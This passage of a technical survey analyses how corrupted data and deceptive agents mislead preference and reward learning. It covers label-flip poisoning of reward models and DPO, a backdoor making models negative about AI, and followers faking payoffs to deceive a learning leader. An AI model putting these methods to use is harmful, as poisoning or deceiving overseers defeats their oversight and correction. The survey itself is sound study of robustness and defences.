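Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and tr Σ is the total variance of the noise across the components of δₖ. L is a Lipschitz constant, so each uₖ changes by at most L per unit of distance. Δ bounds the difference between the largest and smallest slack, and C bounds a ratio of gradients.

A learner can't use this bound to find out how wrong its recovered constraint is, because the bound concerns the agent's chance of failing to hide. Strangely, the guarantee also gets stronger as the agent's information gets worse. The number inside Φ is never negative, so Φ is at least 1/2 and the bound is at least 2⁻ᴷ. As the noise vanishes, the bound tends to 1. If there are 100 observations and the number inside Φ is 3, the agent's chance of failure is at most 87%. Doubling the noise's standard deviation, with the other constants fixed, lowers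 the bound to 0.1%.

This is partly because Pattanayak and colleagues count a margin equal to the target as a failure. The agent's calculation puts the margin exactly on the target, so an agent with perfect information fails every time. A more sensible reason is that the margin is the smallest of many slacks, so it stays high only if all of them do. With many noisy observations, there is a good chance that at least one slack falls.

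The proof itself has more serious problems. It compares the slacks under the true and the noisy utility at the same response, and applies a first-order condition for each:

λₖ∇uₖ = ∇g and λ̂ₖ(∇uₖ + δₖ) = ∇g.

Both conditions can hold only if δₖ points along the gradient of g or directly against it. A Gaussian vector with two or more components and a nonsingular covariance does so with probability zero. The agent chose its response using the noisy utility, so the second condition holds and the first generally does not.

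In the two-utility example with a = 1, noise of (0.2, −0.2) makes the agent pick about (1.19, 0.81) instead of (1,1). The true utility's gradient there is about (0.84, 1.24), which is not a multiple of the constraint's gradient, (1,1). Noise of (0.2, 0.2) satisfies both conditions, but it adds the same amount to the utility of every bundle on the budget line, so the agent still picks (1,1). The proof only covers noise that doesn't change what the agent picks under a given limit.

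The next step requires a lower bound on how far uₖ falls below its tangent:

uₖ(β̂ₖ) + ∇uₖ(β̂ₖ)·(β̂ⱼ − β̂ₖ) − uₖ(β̂ⱼ) ≥ ‖∇uₖ(β̂ₖ) − ∇uₖ(β̂ⱼ)‖² / 2L.

This is a standard inequality for concave functions whose gradient is Lipschitz with constant L, but Pattanayak and colleagues assume only that the function itself is Lipschitz. A function of one variable that rises with slope 2 up to zero and slope 1 afterwards is increasing, concave and Lipschitz with L = 2. Between the points −0.1 and 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.1 and the right-hand side is 0.25, so the inequality fails. It still fails if the kink is rounded off slightly. Assuming a Lipschitz gradient would repair this step but exclude some utilities that the theorem claims to cover.

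There are also two smaller errors. The proof replaces the variance of δₖ·∇g, which is ∇g′Σ∇g, with the generally larger quantity tr Σ · ‖∇g‖². With independent noise of equal size in six components, this overstates the standard deviation by a factor of about 2.4 and makes the bound too small. The denominator in the definition of C contains a minimum over all pairs of observations, including each observation paired with itself. As written, the denominator is therefore zero and no finite C exists. Excluding those pairs fixes this.

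The proof does not establish the bound, though none of this shows that the bound is false. If the noise does lie along the gradient, the proof's formula for the change in each slack in terms of the two multipliers is correct. A bound of similar form then seems to follow for that special noise, given a linear budget, a Lipschitz gradient, and corrections to the variance and to the sign of the change in the multiplier. The test for constraints and the formula for ĝ do not rely on the bound, so they are unaffected. An agent that knows Σ and has a reasonable model of the utilities would do better to estimate its chance of failure by simulation than to rely on the bound.

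The longer radar paper by Pattanayak and colleagues restates the constraint test without repeating this bound, and leaves noisy probes to future work. The probes determine the utility functions in this setting, so noisy probes raise much the same question as false utility functions. The paper does analyse fixed errors of bounded size, which model an adversary better than Gaussian noise does, but these errors are in the observer's measurements of the responses. It gives a lower bound, without proof, on how much masking remains. The paper's measure of masking is also inconsistent. Pattanayak and colleagues define the remaining masking as the margin with masking divided by the margin without it, and say that with no errors this equals η, the degree of masking the agent chose. But their masking rule reduces the margin to at most 1 − η of its original value, so an agent that chose η = 0.9 would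 have a ratio of at most 0.1.

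## Falsified choice records and the gap between options

An intruder who can edit an agent's choices does not need to change any utility functions. In the two-observation example, the agent buys (4,1) at prices (1,2) and (1,4) at prices (2,1). Suppose the intruder replaces the second purchase with (2.5,1), which also costs 6.

| | Cost of (4,1) | Cost of (2.5,1) | Cost of (1,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
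| At prices (1,2) | 6 (chosen) | 4.5 | 9 |
| At prices (2,1) | 9 | 6 (false record) | 6 |

At prices (2,1), the agent now seems to have chosen (2.5,1) when (1,4) cost the same, so it must like (2.5,1) at least as much as (1,4). At prices (1,2), it bought (4,1) although (2.5,1) was cheaper, so it must like (4,1) strictly more than (2.5,1). No choice in the data reverses this ranking, so the data still satisfy GARP.

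With the false record, every utility function that fits the data ranks (4,1) above (1,4). The true data left the pair unranked, and an agent that maximises √x + √y is indifferent between the two. With both multipliers in Afriat's inequalities set to 1, the true data allow the utility of (4,1) minus that of (1,4) to be anywhere from −3 to 3, and the false record narrows this range to between 1.5 and 3.

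The feasibility margin doesn't reveal the falsified record. With both multipliers fixed at 1, the largest possible margin falls from 3 to 0.75. But if the multipliers only have to average 1, the analyst can bring the margin arbitrarily close to 3 by letting the first multiplier approach 0 and the second approach 2.

At prices of (1,1) and an income of 5, the false record is almost as useful as the true one for forecasting purchases. The true record implies that the agent would buy between 1 and 4 units of each good, and the false record implies the same, except that it rules out (1,4). But an observer who used the false record to decide whether to give the agent (4,1) or (1,4) would always give it (4,1), even if the agent actually preferred (1,4).

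Adding more honest purchases would not weaken the false one's effect, because a revealed-preference test treats each record as a strict constraint. If the honest purchases contradicted the false one, the data would fail GARP; otherwise, (4,1) would stay ranked above (1,4). The contamination rate does matter for methods that average over many noisy choices.

### Votes on a pair of options

The Bradley-Terry model gives each option a score r and assumes that people prefer A to B with probability

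p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Solving for the difference in scores gives the gap between the options as the log-odds of preference:

r(A) − r(B) = ln( p / (1 − p) ).

If 60% of people prefer A to B, the gap between the two options' scores is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Doubling all the scores would predict a more lopsided vote, so the gap has a fixed scale and, unlike the gap between Afriat utilities, needs no normalisation.

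Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, with unlimited data, the fitted model reproduces the preference rates in the data as long as some set of scores can produce those rates. The model therefore also reproduces rates that an adversary has altered, so the shift in the gap between options follows from the shift in the rate.

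Write ε for the contamination rate. If each vote flips at random with probability ε, the share for A becomes

p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε.

With p = 0.60 and ε = 10%, the share after flipping is 0.58, and the gap falls to 0.323. Random flips pull the share towards one half, and move it past one half only if more than half the votes flip. They leave at most a fraction 1 − 2ε of the gap, so flipping 25% of the votes is always enough to halve it.

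Now suppose the adversary replaces a share ε of the votes, picked without looking at them, with votes for the worse option B. Only the remaining votes can favour A, so its share becomes (1 − ε)p. With the same numbers this is 0.54, and the gap falls to 0.160. The order reverses once (1 − ε)p is below one half, which happens when

ε > 1 − 1/(2p).

For p = 0.60 the threshold is 16.7%. An adversary who can read the votes can reverse the order with fewer changes by changing only votes for A. A's share is then p − ε, so the order reverses once ε exceeds p − 1/2, which is 10% here.

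The table shows the gap after each kind of interference at a contamination rate of 10%.

| True share for A | True gap | Random flips | Replaced by votes for B | Only votes for A flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.201 | 0.160 | −0.020 | −0.201 |
| 60% | 0.405 | 0.323 | 0.160 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.847 | 0.663 | 0.532 | 0.405 |
| 90% | 2.197 | 1.516 | 1.450 | 1.386 |

Falsified votes reverse the order of two options most easily when the contest is close, but they distort the size of the gap most when people nearly agree. If 60% prefer A, replacing 1% of the votes with votes for B lowers the gap by only about 0.025. If 99% prefer A, it lowers the gap by 0.70, from 4.60 to 3.90, because the few votes for B almost double. An analyst who needs only the order can ignore this error, but one who multiplies the gap by a price or a probability can't.

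Some agents that the literature calls adversarial do less damage than this. *Adversarial Top-K Ranking* (2016) models crowdsourced comparisons as a mixture of votes from a faithful and an adversarial population. If the adversarial voters have the opposite preferences and vote with the same noise as everyone else, the result is the same as random flips. Unlike a saboteur who never votes for A, these voters sometimes do.

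An adversary needs about twice as many forged votes as altered ones to erase a lead. If 60 of 100 people prefer A, the adversary must add 20 votes for B to produce a tie, which is 16.7% of the new total of 120. Changing 10 existing votes also produces a tie, because each change takes a vote from A and gives one to B. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026), which calculates how many corrupted records the top place on a leaderboard can withstand, likewise counts an altered record as about two forged ones.

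### Damage that spreads to other comparisons

An adversary can change the gap between A and B without altering any votes on that pair. Suppose people compare each pair of A, B and C equally often, and the true gap is 0.405 both between A and B and between B and C. The gap between A and C is then 0.811, so 69.2% prefer A to C. An adversary can make A and C tie by flipping some of the votes on that pair, amounting to 6.4% of all votes.

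No set of scores can now match all three rates, since A should be level with C but also two steps above it. Pukdee and colleagues show that in such cases the fit settles on the compromise closest to the observed rates in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here the compromise puts A only 0.134 above B. The honest votes still favour A over B by 60 to 40, but the model predicts 53 to 47. (This misfit is a clue. An analyst who compared the predictions with the votes, pair by pair, would see that something was wrong.)

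Reward models for text share much more information between comparisons than this. Their datasets often contain a single vote per pair, so a model can only judge an answer by what it has in common with other answers. The overall contamination rate is also a poor guide to how badly any particular topic is affected. If 1% of a dataset concerns medical advice, an adversary who falsifies 0.5% of all the labels can reverse half of the medical ones. The threshold of 1 − 1/(2p) applies to the votes on one comparison, or on one kind of comparison, and not to the whole dataset.

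Yang and colleagues work out how flipped labels combine in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They assume a log-linear policy, in which the log-odds between two answers depend linearly on the parameters.

For such a policy, each flip shifts the gradient of the training loss by a fixed amount, equal to the difference between the features of the two answers multiplied by DPO's temperature parameter β. Neither depends on the current parameters. Suppose the model gives the labelled answer an 80% chance of winning. The comparison then pulls the parameters towards that answer with weight 0.2, and after a flip it pulls them the other way with weight 0.8, a total change of 1. At 30% the weights would be 0.7 and 0.3, which also add up to 1.

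Reaching a target policy therefore requires flips whose shifts add up to cancel the pull of the honest data at that target. If no answer's feature vector is longer than 1, each flip contributes at most 2β. The attacker needs at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

flips, where g is the gradient of the honest loss at the target. The honest loss is a sum over comparisons, so apart from the regularisation term, twice as much data of the same kind doubles g and doubles the number of flips. This suggests that an attacker has to falsify a certain share of the data and not a fixed number of labels. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier result of the same kind for attackers who add records.

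The bound is optimistic for the attacker, because it assumes that all the shifts point the same way. If no shift is longer than B and no two have a cosine similarity above μ in absolute value, K flips can move the gradient by at most

B √( K + μK(K − 1) ).

With B = 1, a hundred flips in unrelated directions (μ = 0) can produce a combined shift of at most 10. The limit rises to 45.6 if μ is 0.2, and to 100 if the shifts are all parallel. If the limit is too small for the target, no attack with K flips can succeed. A large enough limit does not guarantee that a successful attack exists.

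Yang and colleagues find a similar identity for reward models that are linear in their features. For other policies, the shift caused by flipping a recorded choice depends on the current parameters, so these bounds do not directly apply to a neural network.

### Matching average features

Many IRL methods learn from demonstrations, such as recorded car journeys, instead of votes. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the common approach, which assumes that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars. The learner looks for a policy with the same average features as the demonstrations. This policy therefore earns the same average reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are.

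Let fᵢ be the features of demonstration i, averaged or totalled over its steps, and let μ be the mean of fᵢ over all N demonstrations. An adversary changes a share ε of them, so that fᵢ becomes f̃ᵢ and the mean becomes μ̃. This matches the definition in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (2022), where the adversary may pick any share below one half and alter those records arbitrarily. Only the altered demonstrations contribute to the change in the mean:

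μ̃ − μ = (1/N) Σ ( f̃ᵢ − fᵢ ), summed over the εN altered demonstrations.

If no demonstration can have a feature vector longer than F, each difference is at most 2F, and therefore

‖μ̃ − μ‖ ≤ 2εF.

The shift is at most twice the contamination rate times the largest feature average. This bound holds even if the demonstrations are not independent and the adversary reads all of them first. It does require a limit on the feature values. Without one, an adversary could move the mean any distance with a single record, for example by entering a speed of a million kilometres an hour, so the learner has to reject impossible values before averaging.

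*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) bounds the difference in reward between two policies by the distance between their average features, provided the true weight vector has length at most 1. A learner that exactly matches the corrupted mean therefore earns at most 2εF less reward than the demonstrations did. With 5% contamination and F = 1, the difference is at most 0.1.

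This bound protects a learner that imitates, but not one that recovers a reward and then maximises it. For example, a driver might take route A on 55% of days and route B on the rest, with each route having a single feature of its own. An adversary replaces 10% of the journeys, picked blindly, with journeys along B. The average features move from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.495, 0.505), a distance of 0.078, well within the bound of 0.2. A learner that matches the new averages takes route A on 49.5% of days instead of 55%, so the corruption does little harm.

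Maximum-entropy IRL infers a reward from the same numbers by finding the most random policy that matches the averages. For a single choice between two routes, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry calculation, and the reward gap between A and B goes from 0.201 to −0.020. A car that maximises this reward will take route B every day, however small the gap. The small shift in the features was enough to reverse the preference because the original gap was also small.

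The recovered weights have no comparable guarantee, since many different weights lead to policies with the same average features, as the *Primer* points out.

Estimation errors can persist even without an adversary. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proves that, with several merely suboptimal demonstrators, maximum-entropy and Bradley-Terry ranking estimators can keep a constant error even when the demonstrations contain enough information to make another method's error arbitrarily small. Both estimators fit one objective to all the demonstrations, whereas the other method keeps only the rewards compatible with every demonstrator.

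### Random errors in reward models

Some experiments on language models measure the gap between options, others measure only whether the model ranks the better answer first, and others measure what a model does after training.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the first two on the same models. He trained reward models with two architectures, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. He randomly swapped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels and tested the models on 8,552 unaltered pairs.

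At 10% contamination, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. It was still above 61% at 30% contamination, and fell to 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, only when half the labels were swapped. The average gap between the better and worse answers shrank much faster. Wu estimates that it halves at 16.3% contamination for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one.

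The Bradley-Terry calculation explains why accuracy is so insensitive to random flips. They shrink every gap but do not reverse any, so a model with enough data would keep the right order almost until the labels became pure noise. The 32.6% figure is harder to explain, because 25% should always be enough. A network that sees each comparison once may not have learned the full gap in the first place. The estimate also comes from a curve fitted to five contamination rates, with none between 30% and 50%.

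Accuracy on the test set also hides changes in individual comparisons. With 10% of the labels swapped at random, the smaller model reversed 11% of the preferences it had when trained on clean labels, and with 30% it reversed 20%. Swaps confined to the closest 30% of comparisons reversed 40%, twice as many as random swaps at 30%, while swaps confined to the clearest 30% reversed 23%. This matters even without an adversary, since honest mistakes are presumably more common on close comparisons.

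Wu then used the reward models to select answers. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 candidates, the corrupted reward model selected the one it scored highest, and the reward model trained on clean labels scored that choice. Selection helped less as contamination rose, and at 50% it was no better than picking at random. The scores that every corrupted model gave its own choices still rose with the number of candidates. That is bound to happen, because the maximum of more numbers is larger, but a developer watching only those scores would think selection was working.

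Asking the annotators to confirm their choices might not reveal a falsified record. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared answers from an AI system and then had to justify some of their choices. In 200 cases the page showed them the answer they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They failed to object in 91% of these cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected. The swap would have been easier to notice if the page had shown the two answers side by side.

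### Deliberate errors in reward models

Small rates do much more harm when someone chooses the labels. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons, mostly about safety. They flipped between 0.5% and 5% of the labels, either at random or chosen to damage the model's judgement of safety. They then scored the models on the safety and chat sections of RewardBench, a public test in which a reward model has to put the better of two answers first. The results for the smaller model were:

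| Labels flipped | Safety, random | Safety, chosen | Chat, random | Chat, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 | 88.3 | 87.7 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 91.3 |

When the attacker chose which labels to flip, flipping 0.5% of them, or about 510 comparisons, lowered the model's safety score by 9 points. Flipping ten times as many at random did not lower it. The larger model followed the same pattern, falling from 94.9 to 86.9 when the attacker chose 0.5% of the labels and to 75.1 when the attacker chose 5%.

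The chat scores barely moved under the chosen flips, so a developer who checked only the reward model's general quality would have missed the attack. With a less specific choice of labels, flipping 5% lowered the smaller model's chat score to 57.5, which is close to guessing and hard to overlook.

Random flips had little effect on the safety score, but flipping 5% of the labels lowered the chat score by about 5 points for the smaller model and 4 for the larger one, though Shi and colleagues describe the effect on both scores as minimal. Part of this drop may be chance, since the chat score rose by 2.5 points when 0.5% of the labels were flipped, and random errors are unlikely to have caused that rise.

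Like the attack of Kusaka and colleagues, these attacks assume an attacker who can see the whole dataset. Shi and colleagues also did not use the poisoned reward models to train a language model, so the experiment does not show how much less safe the final system would be.

### Language models trained on false preferences

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) measured how random flips affect the finished model. They used DPO to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons, three times at each flip rate. A separate reward model compared each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained on the original labels. A score of 50% means the two were equally good.

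| Labels flipped at random | Win rate against the model with original labels |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 45.9% |
| 20% | 41.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% |

Random errors at 10% therefore do some harm, though not a great deal, and at 30% the damage is obvious. This is a more sensitive measure than the pairwise accuracy in Wu's experiment. The judge here was itself a reward model, so the numbers reflect its taste and not necessarily that of human readers. (Luo and colleagues developed a correction that prevents most of this loss, which belongs with the other methods for learning from corrupted data.)

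They also ran simulations with known true preferences and flip rates from 10% to 40%. When the flips were random, the preference direction that DPO learned was off by 0.38 radians on average, or 22 degrees. When the flips occurred at the same overall rates but depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the error was 0.59 radians, or 34 degrees. With all the labels correct, it was about 9 degrees in both cases. Random flips mostly weaken the signal, which makes the estimate noisier, while flips tied to a feature also lead the model to give weight to that feature.

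Yang and colleagues tested an attack on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, flipping 7 of them (14%) to steer a log-linear policy towards a target. The trained policy ended up 0.012 from the target and 0.224 from the policy that the honest labels would have produced, measured by the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The attack worked, but they had constructed the target from a known set of 7 flips, so it was reachable by design. The result doesn't show that flipping 14% would be enough to reach a target that an attacker cared about.

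A higher poisoning rate can also have surprisingly little effect. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, study backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a trigger appears. In their preference-training experiment, the trigger was any prompt about AI, and the attacker wanted the model to be negative about AI without being asked. They trained two language models with DPO on HH-RLHF comparisons after poisoning 10% of them.

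On new prompts about AI, the share of negative answers rose from 1% to 30% for Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% for Qwen2.5-7B. When Wu and colleagues instead used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers directly, poisoning 2% to 10% of the examples gave success rates of 82% to 100%. The comparison is only rough because the supervised experiments used other models and mostly other tasks and triggers.

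The models seldom produced the kind of answer the attacker preferred when given new prompts, even though the attack had reversed the gap between options in almost all the poisoned pairs. After training, Pythia gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the alternative in 98.7% of those pairs, up from 6.5%. For Qwen, the share rose from 1.3% to 99.6%.

Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because DPO trains only the relative preference between two answers. Suppose a model gives the attacker's answer a probability of 0.001 and the alternative 0.002. If training changes these to 0.0008 and 0.0002, the log of their ratio rises from −0.69 to 1.39, and the model is now four times as likely to write the attacker's answer as the alternative. But it is less likely to write the attacker's answer than before, because both answers lost probability to answers that are not in the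 data.

Both models' helpfulness scores rose during the poisoned training, by 1 point for Pythia and 18 for Qwen. The unpoisoned 90% of the data may well have caused the increases, but a developer who looked only at these scores would have had no reason to suspect the other 10%.

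## Agents that behave as if they had another objective

The best-developed theory of agents that mislead an observer through their choices concerns Stackelberg games, such as one where a security agency leads and a smuggler follows. A leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs can try out commitments, watch the responses and work out which payoffs would explain them. If the follower responds as if it had other payoffs, the leader will learn a false utility function from the follower's choices alone.

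### A follower that always plays left

Consider this game, with the leader's payoff first in each cell.

| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays top | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays bottom | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The leader gets 1 more from playing top than from playing bottom, whatever the follower does. If both players moved at once, she would therefore play top, the follower would play left, and each would get 1.

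Committing first lets the leader do better. Suppose she announces that she will play top with probability x. The follower then earns x on average from playing left and 1 − x from playing right, so an honest follower plays right as long as x is at most 1/2. (Theorists usually assume the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, since she could make right strictly better by lowering x slightly.) Against right she earns 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x, so her best choice is x = 1/2, which gives her 2.5 and the follower 0.5.

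Now suppose the follower plays left against every commitment, as if left were dominant. The leader concludes that the follower will never play right, so she always plays top, and both players get 1. This doubles the follower's payoff and eliminates everything the leader gained by committing first. The follower has no reason to stop pretending once the leader has committed to top, because left is its best response to top.

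Another lie gives the follower almost the same payoff and harms the leader much less. Suppose the follower acts as if the bottom right cell were worth 0.01 to it instead of 1, and acts on its true payoffs for the other cells. It then plays right only if the leader plays top at most about 1% of the time. Her best commitment is now to play top about 1% of the time, which gives her 2.01 and the follower 0.99. The harm to the leader therefore depends on which false objective the follower adopts, and a follower that cares only about its own payoff has almost no reason to choose the most harmful one.

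### Which outcomes a follower can bring about

The leader can guarantee herself a minimum payoff, called her maximin value, by choosing the commitment with the highest worst-case payoff. In the example this value is 1, which she gets by always playing top. The follower cannot keep her payoff below this value by lying, since she would do better with the safe commitment.

In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues call a leader's commitment and a follower's response inducible if the follower could make that pair the leader's optimum by faking its payoffs. They prove that a pair is inducible exactly when it gives the leader at least her maximin value.

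A follower could try to induce a pair by giving the desired response to the desired commitment and answering every other commitment with whatever hurts the leader most, but there may be no payoffs that explain this behaviour. The follower's expected payoffs are linear in the leader's probabilities, so a response that is best against two commitments is also best against every mixture of them. A follower that played left when the chance of top was 20% or 60%, but right when it was 40%, would reveal that it was pretending.

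The follower therefore needs a full set of false payoffs. Let u be the leader's payoff, and let the follower's target be the commitment x* and the response j. For the other responses, or a suitable subset of them, the follower claims payoffs exactly opposite to the leader's. For j it claims

ũ(x, j) = −u(x, k) + α( u(x*, j) − u(x, j) ),

where k is whichever response in the subset is worst for the leader at x*, and α is a positive number. Under these payoffs j can beat k only where the leader gets no more from j than she does at the target. Against any other commitment, the follower appears to want to hurt her.

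In the example, take bottom and right as the target and set α to 1. The false payoffs for left are −1 against top and 0 against bottom, and those for right are −2 and 0. A follower with these payoffs would play right only if the leader never played top, so the leader always plays bottom. Her payoff is then 2, and the follower's true payoff is 1. Birmpas and colleagues use Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, to show that a suitable subset and α always exist, which is the difficult part of the proof.

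The follower can compute its best lie, including the false payoffs, in time polynomial in the size of the game. For each of its responses, it solves a linear program to find the leader's commitment that maximises its own true payoff while giving the leader at least her maximin value. The program is linear because both payoffs are linear in the leader's probabilities. In the example, the best commitment for the response left is to always play top, and for right it is to always play bottom. Both give the follower a payoff of 1.

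The false payoffs might leave the leader with several equally good commitments, some of them bad for the follower. Consider a second game, in which the leader gets 1 from top and left and 0 from everything else. The follower gets 0.1 from right whatever she does, while left gives it 1 if she plays bottom and 0 if she plays top. If the follower is honest, the leader plays top 90% of the time and the follower gets 0.1. If it claims that right is worth 1, it can get 1 if she always plays bottom, but she expects 0 from every commitment and has no reason to choose that one. If it instead claims that right is worth 0.99, her only best commitment is to play top 1% of the time, and the follower gets 0.99.

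This kind of adjustment works whenever the leader has a single best action against each of the follower's responses. For any positive ε, the follower can then find payoffs that make the equilibrium unique and leave it at most ε worse off than its best lie would. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the adjustment works in the second game even though both of the leader's actions earn 0 against right. Without the condition, the follower can lose more. Birmpas and colleagues give a game in which the follower can get 1 if the leader breaks ties in the follower's favor, but 0 if the follower has to make the equilibrium unique.

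All this assumes that the follower knows the leader's payoffs. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) proves that the follower can learn what it needs to know about them by experiment. For instance, if the follower acts as if left were dominant, the leader commits to her best action against left, and the follower sees what that action is. A polynomial number of such experiments is enough to find the best lie. The method works only if the leader treats the follower as a new opponent in each experiment, which is plausible on a website where one person can open many accounts but less so for a smuggler whom the patrols already know.

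A follower can mislead even a leader who never tries to infer its rewards. In *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024), the leader sees only her own rewards and uses a no-regret algorithm, which gradually favours the actions that have given her the highest rewards. A follower that knows both players' rewards can commit in advance to responses that lead her to settle on the action it wants.

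### Policies that make lying unprofitable

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* deals with followers limited to a fixed set of types. The follower's problem is trivial because it can try every type, but the leader's is difficult. She commits to a policy that specifies how she will play against each type she might identify, and the follower then decides which type to imitate.

In the first game, suppose some followers have the payoffs in the table and the rest genuinely prefer left whatever the leader does. If she plays the usual optimum against whichever type she identifies, every follower plays left and she gets 1. She has two ways to prevent this:

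- She can reward honesty by always playing bottom against followers that reveal the payoffs in the table. They get 1, as much as they would by lying, and she gets 2 from them.
- She can penalise followers that always play left by playing top against them only half the time. Lying then earns 0.5, no more than honesty does. She gets 2.5 from the followers in the table but only 0.5 from those that really prefer left.

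If a share p of followers have the payoffs in the table, the first policy gives her 1 + p on average and the second gives her 0.5 + 2p, so the penalty is better when p is above one half. It is also harder for her to stick to, because once she has identified a follower that always plays left, she would do better by always playing top.

The leader can sometimes induce followers to be honest while giving up very little of her own payoff. In a poaching example from the same paper, a ranger patrols one of two areas. Type A poachers gain 3 from a successful raid on area 1 and 1/3 from one on area 2, type B poachers gain 1 from either, and both types lose 1 if the ranger catches them. The ranger gets 1 for catching a poacher in area 1, 0.99 for catching one in area 2, and −1 for missing one. With her best patrol against each type, she gets 0.5 against an honest type A and 0 against type B. But type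 A gains by imitating type B, which leaves her with 0 against both.

Her best patrol against type B splits her time equally, which leaves type B indifferent between the areas. If she patrols area 1 slightly more, type B raids area 2, and she gets −0.005 instead of 0. To imitate type B, a type A poacher then has to raid area 2, which is worse for it than being honest. If the types are equally common, she averages 0.2475, compared with 0.25 if everyone were honest and 0 if she ignored the deception.

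Finding the best policy is much harder in general. With n types, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/n of the best achievable payoff unless P = NP, even if the follower has only three actions. The problem becomes a linear program if the leader may randomise over outcomes for each type and must make honesty optimal for every type. It is also tractable when the number of types is small and fixed.

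In *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) study security games, in which a defender guards targets and an attacker picks one to attack. If the attacker can imitate any type of attacker, it always has an optimal lie that leads the defender to play her maximin strategy, which she could have computed without learning anything about it. Usually the attacker can do this by pretending that the game is zero-sum, meaning that its gains are exactly her losses.

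For example, suppose the defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either of two targets, but the attacker gains 3 from the first and 1 from the second. If the attacker is honest, a single guard spends three quarters of the time at the first target, and the defender's expected loss is 0.25. If the attacker pretends to value both equally, the guard divides the time equally, the defender's expected loss doubles to 0.5, and the attacker's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.5.

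Gan and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best policy in security games with a finite list of attacker types. They judge a policy by the worst ratio, over all types, between what the defender gets and what she would get if the attacker were honest. The ratio allows for attackers who really want the opposite of what she wants, since no policy can get more than the maximin value from them.

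In simulations with randomly generated attackers, the defender lost very little by ignoring deception. The loss became large when Gan and colleagues added a zero-sum attacker to every list. The first result is therefore weak evidence that ignoring deception is safe, because it probably reflects how rarely a random list contains a very useful lie. *Imitative Follower Deception* also reports small losses in most random games, partly because deception sometimes helps the leader.

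Its example is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get −2 if they defect and −1 if they cooperate. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 0 and leaves the other with −3. An honest follower always defects, so both get −2. If the follower pretends to like mutual cooperation just enough to cooperate when the leader always does, both get −1. (The false value of 1 that the paper gives for mutual cooperation is too high if the leader can randomise. She would then cooperate only half the time and get −0.5, leaving the follower with −2.)

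### Followers that plan ahead

A follower may have to accept worse payoffs while the leader is learning. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, use this against it by making the leader slow to react. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the follower discounts each later round by a factor γ, and the leader waits D rounds before using a response. A lie can then gain the follower at most

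γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + … = γᴰ / (1 − γ),

so it will never give up more than this in the current round.

In the first game, playing left instead of right lowers the follower's payoff by 1 − 2x. If the delay means it will give up at most 0.05, it can pretend to prefer left only when x is at least 0.475. The leader can safely play top with probability x just under 0.475 and get almost 2.475, close to the 2.5 she would get from an honest follower.

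The required delay depends heavily on the follower's patience. Limiting the sacrifice to 0.05 takes a delay of 51 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 757 if it is 0.99. The delay slows the leader's learning, and Haghtalab and colleagues show that her extra loss grows with 1/(1 − γ). Their more careful algorithms process responses in batches, so that in several settings the delay adds to the loss instead of multiplying all of it.

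This defence gives no guarantee against a follower that doesn't discount the future. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies such a follower in a game with quadratic costs. The leader estimates the follower's type from noisy observations of its actions and uses the estimate to set incentives. A budget limits the follower's total squared deviation from its best short-run response.

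Over T rounds, the leader's unavoidable loss compared with knowing the follower's type grows like the larger of log T and the follower's budget, but no faster than T. A follower with a fixed total budget therefore does little lasting harm. If the budget lets it deviate by a constant amount in every round, the leader's loss grows in proportion to T, whatever learning method she uses.

The proof considers two nearby types, the first of which would like the leader to mistake it for the second. The first type can produce the same observations as the second by adding a constant to the second type's deviations. If the leader could identify both types accurately, the first would profit from this imitation, and she would then misidentify it. With a fixed learning rule, a larger budget can also help the leader. Güçlü and colleagues give an example in which her estimates are biased and the follower's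 manipulation partly cancels the bias.

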